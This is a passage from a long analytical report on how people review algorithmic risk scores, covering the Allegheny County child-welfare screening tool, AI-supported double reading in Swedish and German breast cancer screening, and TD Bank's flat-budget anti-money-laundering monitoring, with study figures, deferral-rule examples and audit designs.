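|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, 2016–18 (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 20 points |
| Workers with the score, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |
| Workers before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |

The comparison is imperfect because the hypothetical rule would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. But a stricter rule that investigated only children with the mandatory label would have covered about 27% of them and still left a gap of 11.7 points.

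Interviews with 13 workers suggest how they narrowed the gap. Many thought the score was too high for families with a long history in public systems. The county's records show a family's use of public services but not its visits to a private therapist, and Black families are more likely to have such records. Workers who discounted old or irrelevant history therefore reduced the gap, often without intending to. Some also allowed for biased reporting. One had a case of a white boy who needed nine root canals, and thought the boy's race was why his dentist hadn't reported the family. Workers also discussed uncertain cases with one another, which may have reduced individual biases.

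A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because if children in one group really are in more danger, investigating both groups equally often would leave some of those children unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and their data can't show how much of the disparity was justified.

Workers can also be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the tool, Black children were 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they find that the tool reduced the overall gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from an original 11 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. Two of the three authors helped to build the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

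They also object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to decide alone. That is true, but the two results are compatible. Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had the score with the score alone, while the other comparison was with workers who lacked it. Workers and score together may well do better on this measure than either alone.

The mandatory label complicates the case for discretion, because a rule that discourages disagreement can correct a reviewer's bias as well as suppress good judgement. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap shrank mainly among high-scoring families, where the label usually applied. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that investigations of such families rose for both races, and slightly more for white children. The label may therefore have pushed staff to investigate some white families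 they would otherwise have screened out.

An experiment elsewhere suggests that a score can help without such a rule. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomised child protection workers' access to a risk score and found that access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, it also reduced hospital admissions for injuries. Because access was random, the experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than any of the Allegheny studies, though only 4% of the children in that agency's caseload were Black.

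### What the workers said

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed the same 13 people and watched most of them at work. Most knew very little about the tool despite years of using it. The county publishes detailed documentation but told its own staff little about how the model worked, fearing they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

So the workers experimented. They bet on what a score would be, or ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see the difference. Many of their guesses about how the tool worked were right, but some were wrong in ways that could matter. Workers believed that more people in a report always raised the score, but additional children lowered it. One was sure that allegations had no effect, then added new ones and saw the score rise. A screener who believed this might adjust for a drug allegation that the score had already counted. Secrecy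 about how the tool worked didn't prevent gaming either, since one worker admitted holding back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly.

A supervisor also saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Nobody could explain the drop, and experiences like this made staff distrust the tool in general.

Some workers felt pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often supervisors overrode the mandatory label. Workers didn't know of any official limit on overrides, but thought they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. Some said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one explained. The investigators who received the resulting cases sometimes complained, and they couldn't see the scores that had led to them.

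Supervisors also had to write an explanation whenever they overrode the label, much as Home Office staff do when they reject a recommendation. Workers said that when they got a reply to their comments at all, it tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped commenting, and workers thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before. The relatively high override rates of 2016 to 2018 may therefore not have lasted.

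The screeners' time frame also differs from the model's. Screeners want to know whether the child is safe now, and ask callers whether there is food in the fridge or a bed with sheets. The model estimates what will happen over two years. The county chose this longer period so that staff would think beyond the immediate allegation. Some workers liked the idea but didn't know how to combine the two judgements. Others rejected it. One pointed out that an investigation itself raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child.

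Scores in the middle of the range were the hardest to use, and workers mostly ignored them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) reports the same pattern in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, but rarely changed a decision to match the score. They justified disagreement by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and lacked context. These reasons may be sound, but people can also use them to defend a decision they have already made, so they are worth checking against individual cases.

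### Objections and the county's defence

All of the Allegheny studies concern one office, and the interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the decisions they are meant to explain. The thirteen people interviewed can describe how cross-checking works but can't show how often it succeeds. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) objects that the tool has made screeners' work more complicated and left them to correct its biases, and their success in doing so is a poor argument for introducing those biases.

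The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, objects to the tool's design. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by Marissa Gerchick, Tobi Jegede and colleagues, examines the values embedded in it. The scoring shows how a technical choice can amount to a policy. Each model's scale divides children into twenty equal groups, so about 30% of children should score 15 or more. In the corrected data, 58% did. One probable reason is that the tool used the higher of two models' scores, and the highest among siblings, which gives large families more chances of a high score. Screeners can't change how the tool calculates a score, although they can disregard the result.

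The county's published defence is more general. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* stresses that the score supports professional judgement and doesn't replace it. It also cites independent evaluations and an ethical review that approved of the tool largely because it improved accuracy. In reply to an earlier critic, Virginia Eubanks, the county suggested it might be unethical not to use such an accurate tool.

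The data support this argument less than the county implies. In Cheng and colleagues' original analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think one can say which is more accurate. Both analyses measure accuracy by later reports and removals, which the workers weren't trying to predict. Rittenhouse and colleagues offer better support. They find that after the county introduced the tool, it missed fewer children whom it later removed and investigated fewer whom it didn't remove. But removal is partly the agency's own decision, so it isn't an independent measure of danger.

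The county also points to its community consultation, which included six meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) notes that the stakeholders named in the official evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. The list does not include parents who had been through an investigation, who might have been able to describe what the records leave out.

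The county was still using the tool as of late October 2026. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to such tools, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination had been open since 2022 and had produced no public findings by July 2026. It also reports that the federal government has offered child welfare agencies up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 to try out predictive analytics, including at hotlines.

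### Making context usable

An agency that copies the score should also copy the screeners' access to evidence that reaches them independently of the model. During the fault, a display of the model's inputs would have shown the same false zeros the model used. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such a display might have exposed the problem, or might have persuaded staff not to look any further. A safer screen would put the call notes and the original, dated records next to the score. Screeners had access to the records before 2016, but hundreds of items are easy to ignore, so the screen should start with those relevant to the allegation.

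Reading the reports takes time, though perhaps less than expected. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or about six minutes each. At that pace, 15,000 calls a year would take between four and five hours of supervisors' time a day. This is feasible only because a screener has already questioned the caller and written the report. If an agency cut the screeners to save money, its supervisors would have little to read in those six minutes.

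Staff also need permission to act on what they find. Monthly meetings about the number of overrides make disagreement feel like misconduct. The analytics team could instead discuss a sample of cases with screeners, including some where they followed the score, and tell them how those cases turned out. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that before the tool, screeners never learned what happened to families after deciding whether to refer them.

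Finally, the county could decide how the two-year forecast should be used. Its page says that staff may respond to a report by offering services or other support instead of opening an investigation. A high score with no sign of immediate danger could be a reason to offer help, while the allegation and the child's present safety would determine whether an investigator should visit. Screeners would then no longer have to choose between ignoring the forecast and investigating a family they believe to be safe.

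## Breast cancer screening and the choice of which scans get two readers

In Allegheny County, every report goes to a screener and a supervisor, whatever its score. Similarly, European breast screening programmes have traditionally had two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A large Swedish trial tested a less labour-intensive arrangement, in which an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

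### Why two people read each scan

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms, and only about five or six scans per thousand lead to a cancer diagnosis. A reader decides whether to recall each woman for more tests. European guidelines recommend two readers because one radiologist often misses a cancer that another would see. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers about 258,000 Danish mammograms, the first reader caught 63.7% of cancers, while two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements caught 73.9%.

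In Germany the two radiologists work independently, and if either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist. In Skåne, the region of southern Sweden where the trial took place, the second reader can see what the first concluded.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one more cancer for every 2,300 scans, which would take a second radiologist about 45 hours to read at 50 scans an hour. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. The idea of rationing second readings is older than the AI. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) asked whether one reader might be enough for women with less dense breasts, in whom screening misses fewer cancers.

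### One reader for most women

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each scan to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The software's scale should have put about a tenth of scans at each score, but 7.2% scored 10.

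The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist had read the scan. About 1% of scans, those with the highest risk, carried an extra flag, and the radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the flag was obviously a false alarm.

Sixteen radiologists did all the reading. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from one group having better radiologists.

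*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) added the cancers found later.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
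| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, as it had in the interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. Lång and colleagues estimated that the interim reduction alone saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

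Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one. They matter most here because they include the cancers that the readers missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was at most 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that criterion. The trial therefore supports the claim that a programme can cut its reading by almost half without missing many more cancers, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

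The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant, but most of it comes from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed anyone. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers. There were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the AI group had also had 93, its figure would still have been 78%. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 were "in situ" (they had not spread into surrounding tissue), though none of the increase was in the lowest grade. The other 53 were invasive and mostly small. Later screening rounds should show whether finding them early prevents advanced cancers.

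MASAI also changed several things at once. Removing a second reader is very unlikely to have raised the number of cancers found, so the increase probably came from the scores and the marks. A programme that only cut the number of readings might get a worse result than Sweden did.

The interim analysis shows why the researchers thought the cut was safe. Among 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7, the readers found six cancers, or about one in 5,000 scans. They found one in 212 at scores of 8 and 9, and one in 14 at a score of 10. A radiologist reading 50 scans an hour would take about 100 hours to find one cancer in the lowest group, and a second radiologist reading the same scans would find even fewer.

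### A warning after the reader has decided

A German study called PRAIM kept two readers for every scan and used AI differently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software, made by Vara, tagged 57% of scans as "normal". It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed an alert only if a radiologist judged such a scan to be clear. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

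This "safety net" alerted radiologists in the AI group on 2,233 scans, fewer than one in a hundred. They changed their minds about 1,077 of these, and 204 of those women had cancer, or one for every 11 alerts. According to the paper, all 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That claim is probably too strong, because the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, or by 17.6%, without more recalls. This estimate is less reliable than MASAI's because the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the viewing software with AI. Some used it to read the "normal" scans one after another, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had a better zoom and made it easier to discuss a scan with colleagues who used it. The control group therefore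 had more of the suspicious scans and more cancers to find.

The raw figures were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of 8%, so more than half of the reported gain comes from a statistical correction. The researchers estimated how likely each scan was to be read with AI, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. This works if those two facts account for everything that affected both whether radiologists used AI and the chance of cancer. If radiologists also switched software because a scan looked odd, the correction would not account for that. A check with a made-up treatment found almost no false effect, which is reassuring, although its margin of error was about ten percentage points either way.

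PRAIM has the advantage of variety, as it involved 119 radiologists and used mammography machines from five manufacturers. MASAI used one reading centre and one make of machine. But some of PRAIM's authors work for Vara, and the paper was published too early to count interval cancers.

### When to pass a case to a person

MASAI's choice was between one reader and two. Many organisations face a starker one, between letting the machine decide and passing the case to a person. The usual deferral rule is to pass on a case when

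expected loss if the person decides + cost of the person's time < expected loss if the machine decides

The expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. The inequality uses much the same quantities as the formula for the value of a review, but here the person replaces the machine instead of checking it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows that if all mistakes are equally harmful and time is free, the case should go to the person whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine.

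*Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which software chooses which cases to pass to a person by considering where that person tends to go wrong as well as its own uncertainty. Most software already reports some measure of confidence, so passing on only the cases it is unsure about is simpler. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) explains that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on those cases, and more useful on others where the model is fairly confident.

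Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases, a mistake costs $1,000, and a person's time costs $10 per case.

| Group | Cases | Machine wrong | Person wrong | Loss per case, machine | Loss per case, person, including time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 0.5% | 1% | $5 | $20 |
| Needs background knowledge | 100 | 10% | 4% | $100 | $50 |
| Hard for both | 100 | 30% | 30% | $300 | $310 |

If the machine decides everything, the expected loss is $44,000. Suppose staff have time for 100 cases. If they get the cases the machine is least sure about, which are the last group, they do no better than the machine and the expected loss rises to $45,000. If they get the cases that need background knowledge, it falls to $39,000. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives the general method for a limited staff, which is to rank cases by how much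 worse the machine would do than the person and give staff those at the top of the list.

When a scan is hard for both the radiologist and the software to read, better evidence is more useful than another opinion. In breast screening, a doubtful scan can lead to an ultrasound, which can provide that evidence.

The rule is hard to apply because somebody has to know how often people go wrong on each kind of case. That requires records of decisions people made without the software, which an organisation may stop collecting once the software is in place. People also differ in how readily they accept the software's advice. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, some radiologists rejected half of the blood clots that the AI flagged and others accepted nearly all of them, even after five years. A rule based on the average radiologist would send both groups the same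 scans.

### What radiologists add

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected the data such a rule needs. They hired 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

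The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did. Confident predictions made the radiologists more accurate, and uncertain ones made them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26 on a scale where 1 means taking it at face value, compared with 0.88 for their own judgement. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both were based on the same image. If a faint shadow both makes the radiologist suspicious and raises the AI's estimate, the radiologist counts the same evidence twice.

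The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, using one finding (cloudy patches in the lung) and assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about half, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate split made fewer costly mistakes than sending every patient to an unassisted radiologist, and it saved $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

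Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work next to the AI instead of with it. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), one of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, wrote a journal editorial with the physician Eric Topol that similarly called for a clear separation of roles.

MASAI appears to contradict this, because its radiologists used the AI's output and found more cancers. One possible explanation is that a mark on a mammogram shows radiologists where to look again, while a probability of 40% gives them nothing to check. The two studies also made different comparisons. MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and it had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we can't rule out that the AI would have done as well by itself.

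The meta-analysis that *READY or Not* cites makes the same distinction. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

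The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

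*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyses data from radiologists, is consistent with this. Agarwal and colleagues cite it as finding that radiologists who judge their own accuracy well gain more from AI. Experience and unaided skill did not reliably predict who would gain.

These results make a good argument for dividing cases between people and machines, but there is little direct evidence that it works. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues found divided the work in advance. The average result of those three was positive but could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues calculated their best split from experimental data and didn't try it in a clinic, where radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult cases.

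### When the software improves

Any split of work between people and machines goes out of date. Suppose a new version of the software in the example above makes mistakes in 4% of the cases that need background knowledge, instead of 10%. The machine's expected loss is now $40, below the person's unchanged $50, so the machine should decide those cases. Giving the software the clinical history could have the same effect, since that history was the radiologists' main advantage in the chest X-ray experiment.

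Newer screening studies have given AI a larger share of the reading than MASAI did. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results were within the trial's preset limits for being no worse than two radiologists. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support was associated with a 13.8% higher detection rate. The reviewers calculate an average across these studies and MASAI but advise against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

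Results from routine use also look promising. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the workload fell by a third. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if radiologists in Germany had not read the scans tagged as normal, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while the estimated gain in detection would have fallen only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the AI group's 154,891 "normal" scans. At the average of 39 seconds per scan, one radiologist would need to read these scans for about 84 hours to find one of those cancers. A health service could reasonably decide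 to use those hours for something else, such as seeing recalled women sooner.

Software updates can also change which scans get two readers, even if nobody changes the cut-off. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and even in MASAI the share of scans scoring 10 was well below the planned tenth. A programme should therefore recheck its cut-off after every update. Lång and colleagues stored the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can test new versions on scans whose outcomes they already know.

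### Cancers with a low score

A danger of MASAI's method is that a cancer the software misses never reaches a second reader. In a retrospective study, *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system gave its top score of 10 to 92.7% of the 949 cancers that two radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40% of 305 interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, about 69 of the cancers found at screening and 183 of the interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two.

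Two radiologists had already missed the cancers in the larger number, so the 69 are the better measure of what the rule puts at risk, and a single reader would probably have found most of them. The worst case would be a type of cancer that the software routinely scores low, because women with it would not get a second reader. Hernström and colleagues found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, the only common type for which the count fell. The difference may be chance, and they cite a study that found no such weakness in the AI, but a programme should keep tracking how many lobular cancers it finds.

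Readers may also rely on the score, as MASAI's designers intended to some extent. They expected low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them look more carefully. Readers evidently still used their own judgement when scores were high, since they recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra flag, despite their instructions.

Too much trust in low scores is harder to detect, because nobody notices the missed cancers at the time. There is a hint of it in PRAIM, where radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 "normal" scans in the AI group but one per 4,300 in the control group, where they weren't using the AI viewer. They may have relaxed when they saw the "normal" tag, and they typically spent 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 on untagged ones. But they may also have moved odd-looking scans to the old software, which would put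 those scans in the control group. The comparison also rests on just 45 cancers. A randomised test that hid the low scores from some readers could settle the question. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could grow over time, which a 20-month trial might not reveal.

Radiologists who always have AI may also lose the ability to work without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. But the breast screening trial, MASAI, provides little evidence about whether skills fade. Nearly all its radiologists had more than five years' experience, and because of random assignment, they read without AI in about half their sessions, which may have kept them in practice. A clinic could copy this by scheduling some unassisted sessions, though it would give up part of the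 saving.

New radiologists are a harder problem. In MASAI, only people with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone. Beginners probably learn a good deal from reading the same scans as a senior colleague, and far fewer scans get two readers under the new method. Fading skills would also distort the deferral rule, which would assign people fewer cases as they made more mistakes and so give them even less practice.

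### Auditing the scans that nobody selected

The standard safeguard is to give a random sample of the single-read scans to a second radiologist, who sees neither the score nor the first reader's conclusion. The sample has to be random because any other selection would depend on somebody's idea of where the mistakes are, which is what the audit is meant to test. A random sample also lets the programme estimate how many cancers were missed. If it audits 5% of these scans and finds one missed cancer, there are probably about 20 in total, though the margin of error is wide.

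In MASAI, about 48,900 scans had one reader. Auditing 5% of them would have added some 2,440 readings, or 49 hours of work, and reduced the saving in readings from 44% to 42%. It might also have led to a few unnecessary recalls.

That takes little work, but a sample of this size is too small to show much about such rare mistakes. Suppose that the single reader overlooks one visible cancer in every 2,000 scans. The audit would find one on average, and nearly a third of the time it would find none. Even after finding none, the programme could not rule out 60 missed cancers among all the single-read scans. It would have to combine several years of audits or pool its results with those of other programmes.

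A programme can learn more from the same reading hours by sampling some scans at a higher rate than others. About 2,500 readings would cover a fifth of the scans with scores of 8 and 9, where missed cancers are probably more common, and a fiftieth of those with lower scores. The estimate then has to be weighted to account for the different sampling rates. The programme should still include scans with the lowest scores, because the software's most confident mistakes would be among them.

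Cancer registries offer another check. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous scan. At that rate, 16 to 25 of the roughly 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group would be oversights, and a radiologist could find them in under two hours of rereading. These scans should be mixed with scans from healthy women to keep hindsight from influencing the result. But registries report a cancer only after it has become noticeable, up to two years after the scan, whereas a random audit can find it in time to recall the woman.

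Audits would matter most in a programme that stopped reading "normal" scans altogether. Radiologists found the 20 cancers in PRAIM only because they were still reading those scans. Auditing 5% of the scans would take one radiologist about 84 hours and find only about one cancer. But if a software update raised the number of missed cancers from 20 to 200, the same audit would find about ten, enough to show that something had gone wrong.

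## TD Bank and the budget limit on checking suspicious transactions

In the Swedish trial, one person read even the scans with low scores. At a bank, nobody looks at a payment unless something, usually software, flags it. The bank sets the software's sensitivity and pays the people who check the flagged payments, so it can reduce their work by making the software less sensitive.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States and part of a Canadian group, did this for years. It accepted the US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* as true when it pleaded guilty to conspiracy in October 2024. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces US rules against money laundering, gave a longer account in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). TD neither admitted nor denied the findings that appear only in that order.

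### From a payment to a report

A large bank's monitoring software checks transactions against rules, which banks call scenarios. One scenario might look for business accounts that take in more than a certain amount of cash within a few days. When transactions meet the conditions, the software raises an alert, and an analyst checks whether there is an innocent explanation. If the analyst doesn't find one, the case gets a fuller investigation. The bank must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, generally within 30 days of detecting them, and police and prosecutors use the reports as leads.

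The thresholds in these scenarios also determine how many alerts analysts have to review. Suppose a rule about cash deposits raises 3,000 alerts a month, 270 of which deserve a report, and the team can review 2,000. A manager could raise the dollar threshold until only 2,000 alerts remain. If launderers' deposits are no larger than honest shopkeepers', this would also remove a third of the reportable cases, and the team would file 180 reports. The manager could instead raise the threshold only for supermarkets and other businesses that normally handle a lot of cash. If this removed 1,000 alerts but only 20 reportable cases, the team would file 250 reports from the same number of alerts.

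TD would have struggled to make the better choice because its software applied the same dollar thresholds to Fortune 500 companies and sole traders.

### A budget that did not grow

Senior executives at TD expected every department's budget to stay the same from year to year, a policy known internally as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, although its profits rose by about 26% over the same period. In 2019 the group's head of anti-money laundering mentioned a "historical underspend" in an email to the executive responsible for the budget, but the budget then stayed essentially flat. The head of anti-money laundering and the officer in charge of the US programme were best placed to ask for more money, but they had a personal reason not to, because both listed working within flat costs as an achievement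 in their annual self-assessments.

The first effects were delays. In 2016 the US investigations unit was more than a dozen people short, according to FinCEN, but its head recommended waiting to hire. By 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were overdue. After a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the head of anti-money laundering suggested looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. The bank cleared the backlog in 2020 with more staff, overtime and contractors. In 2022 the department had fewer people than in 2020, although the number of alerts had kept rising.

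Clearing the alerts also led to more requests to close customers' accounts, which rose by 62.5% in early 2019 as analysts caught up. Until about that summer, a single employee reviewed all such requests for retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whom TD had already decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion through their accounts while the closures were pending.

### Cases that never entered the queue

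Managers could see the overdue alerts but not the alerts that the software never raised, which probably saved the bank far more work. From about 2011, TD's software did not monitor domestic electronic transfers of the kind used for wages and bills, most cheques, or transfers between TD accounts. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion unmonitored, which was 92% of all transactions and 74% of their total value.

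By these figures, unmonitored transactions averaged about $1,250 and monitored ones roughly $5,000. Many of the smaller payments must have been wages and household bills, and a bank could reasonably argue for checking those less closely. But TD later found no record of any risk analysis behind the decision to leave domestic transfers unmonitored. When staff proposed a rule for them in 2012, an executive turned it down.

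TD added no new scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. The reason was often the work a new rule would create. At a budget meeting in August 2019, managers postponed a project to develop scenarios because it would mean new data and "a lot of work effort". In 2021 managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required. The bank's internal auditors had found that some countries on its own high-risk list were missing from the relevant rules, but managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of alerts, so staff could remove countries from the rules but not add any. Adding all the missing countries to the rules on cash machine withdrawals would have increased alerts from those rules by more than 250%.

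TD blamed its old software, which did have technical problems. An upgrade planned for October 2017 was not complete until December 2019, partly because it was short of money and staff, and TD did not put effective manual checks in place in the meantime. The bank also froze changes to its scenarios during the upgrade and again during a later switch to another supplier.

Even when the bank extended its monitoring, the result could be close to useless. In 2020 TD added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These raised an alert when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but Zelle customers could move only $10,000 in 30 days. TD nevertheless cited these scenarios to its regulator as evidence that it was monitoring Zelle.

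As transactions grew and the budget did not, TD's managers increasingly judged a proposed rule by the number of alerts it would add. The rules that would have found the most new cases were the hardest to get approved. By 2020 the investigations unit's status had turned from red to green, which was accurate for the alerts it had received. In 2023 TD compared its old software with the replacement and estimated that it would need almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff to handle what the new system would find, which implied that the existing staff were seeing little more than a third of the work.

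### What the tellers saw

Three money-laundering networks moved at least $671 million through TD. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest, told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive rules of the banks he had tried. He and his associates moved about $474 million between 2018 and early 2021, much of it in cash that he deposited at the counter into other people's accounts. He also gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

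A second network posed as jewellery and precious metals dealers and paid more than $122 million in cash into a single account without setting off one automated alert. In 2011, TD had switched off its rule for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate it, and left it off until late 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the rule would have raised about 161 alerts on this account and 271 on accounts that Sze's network controlled. If each alert took an hour to check, one analyst could have checked all 432 in under three months. The rule would also have raised alerts about honest businesses, so checking all its alerts would have taken longer.

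Branch staff noticed Sze without help from software. When one of them asked how buying more than $1 million of bank cheques with cash in a day could not be money laundering, a back-office colleague replied "oh it 100% is". The tellers knew who was standing at the counter, which wasn't in the data. The callers in Allegheny County also knew things that the data didn't include.

Some of them reported it, but the team that received their reports was also short-staffed. In August 2020 a manager let the team tell branches that they did not need to send more reports on certain customers, including Sze's network, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with what Sze was doing. The team could reasonably complain about repeat reports, since a tenth report on the same customer adds less than the first. But it could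 have reduced the duplicate work by collecting the repeats in one file and giving that file a higher priority, without telling branches they could stop reporting.

### Who paid, and when

TD saved money every year, much as Cigna did by refusing small claims in bulk, but most of the losses came later. In October 2024 FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion, and TD agreed to pay about $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, $450 million to its main banking regulator and $123.5 million to the Federal Reserve. The agencies credited some of these payments against one another, so the total was a little over $3 billion. TD's US bank had earned about $2.3 billion in 2023.

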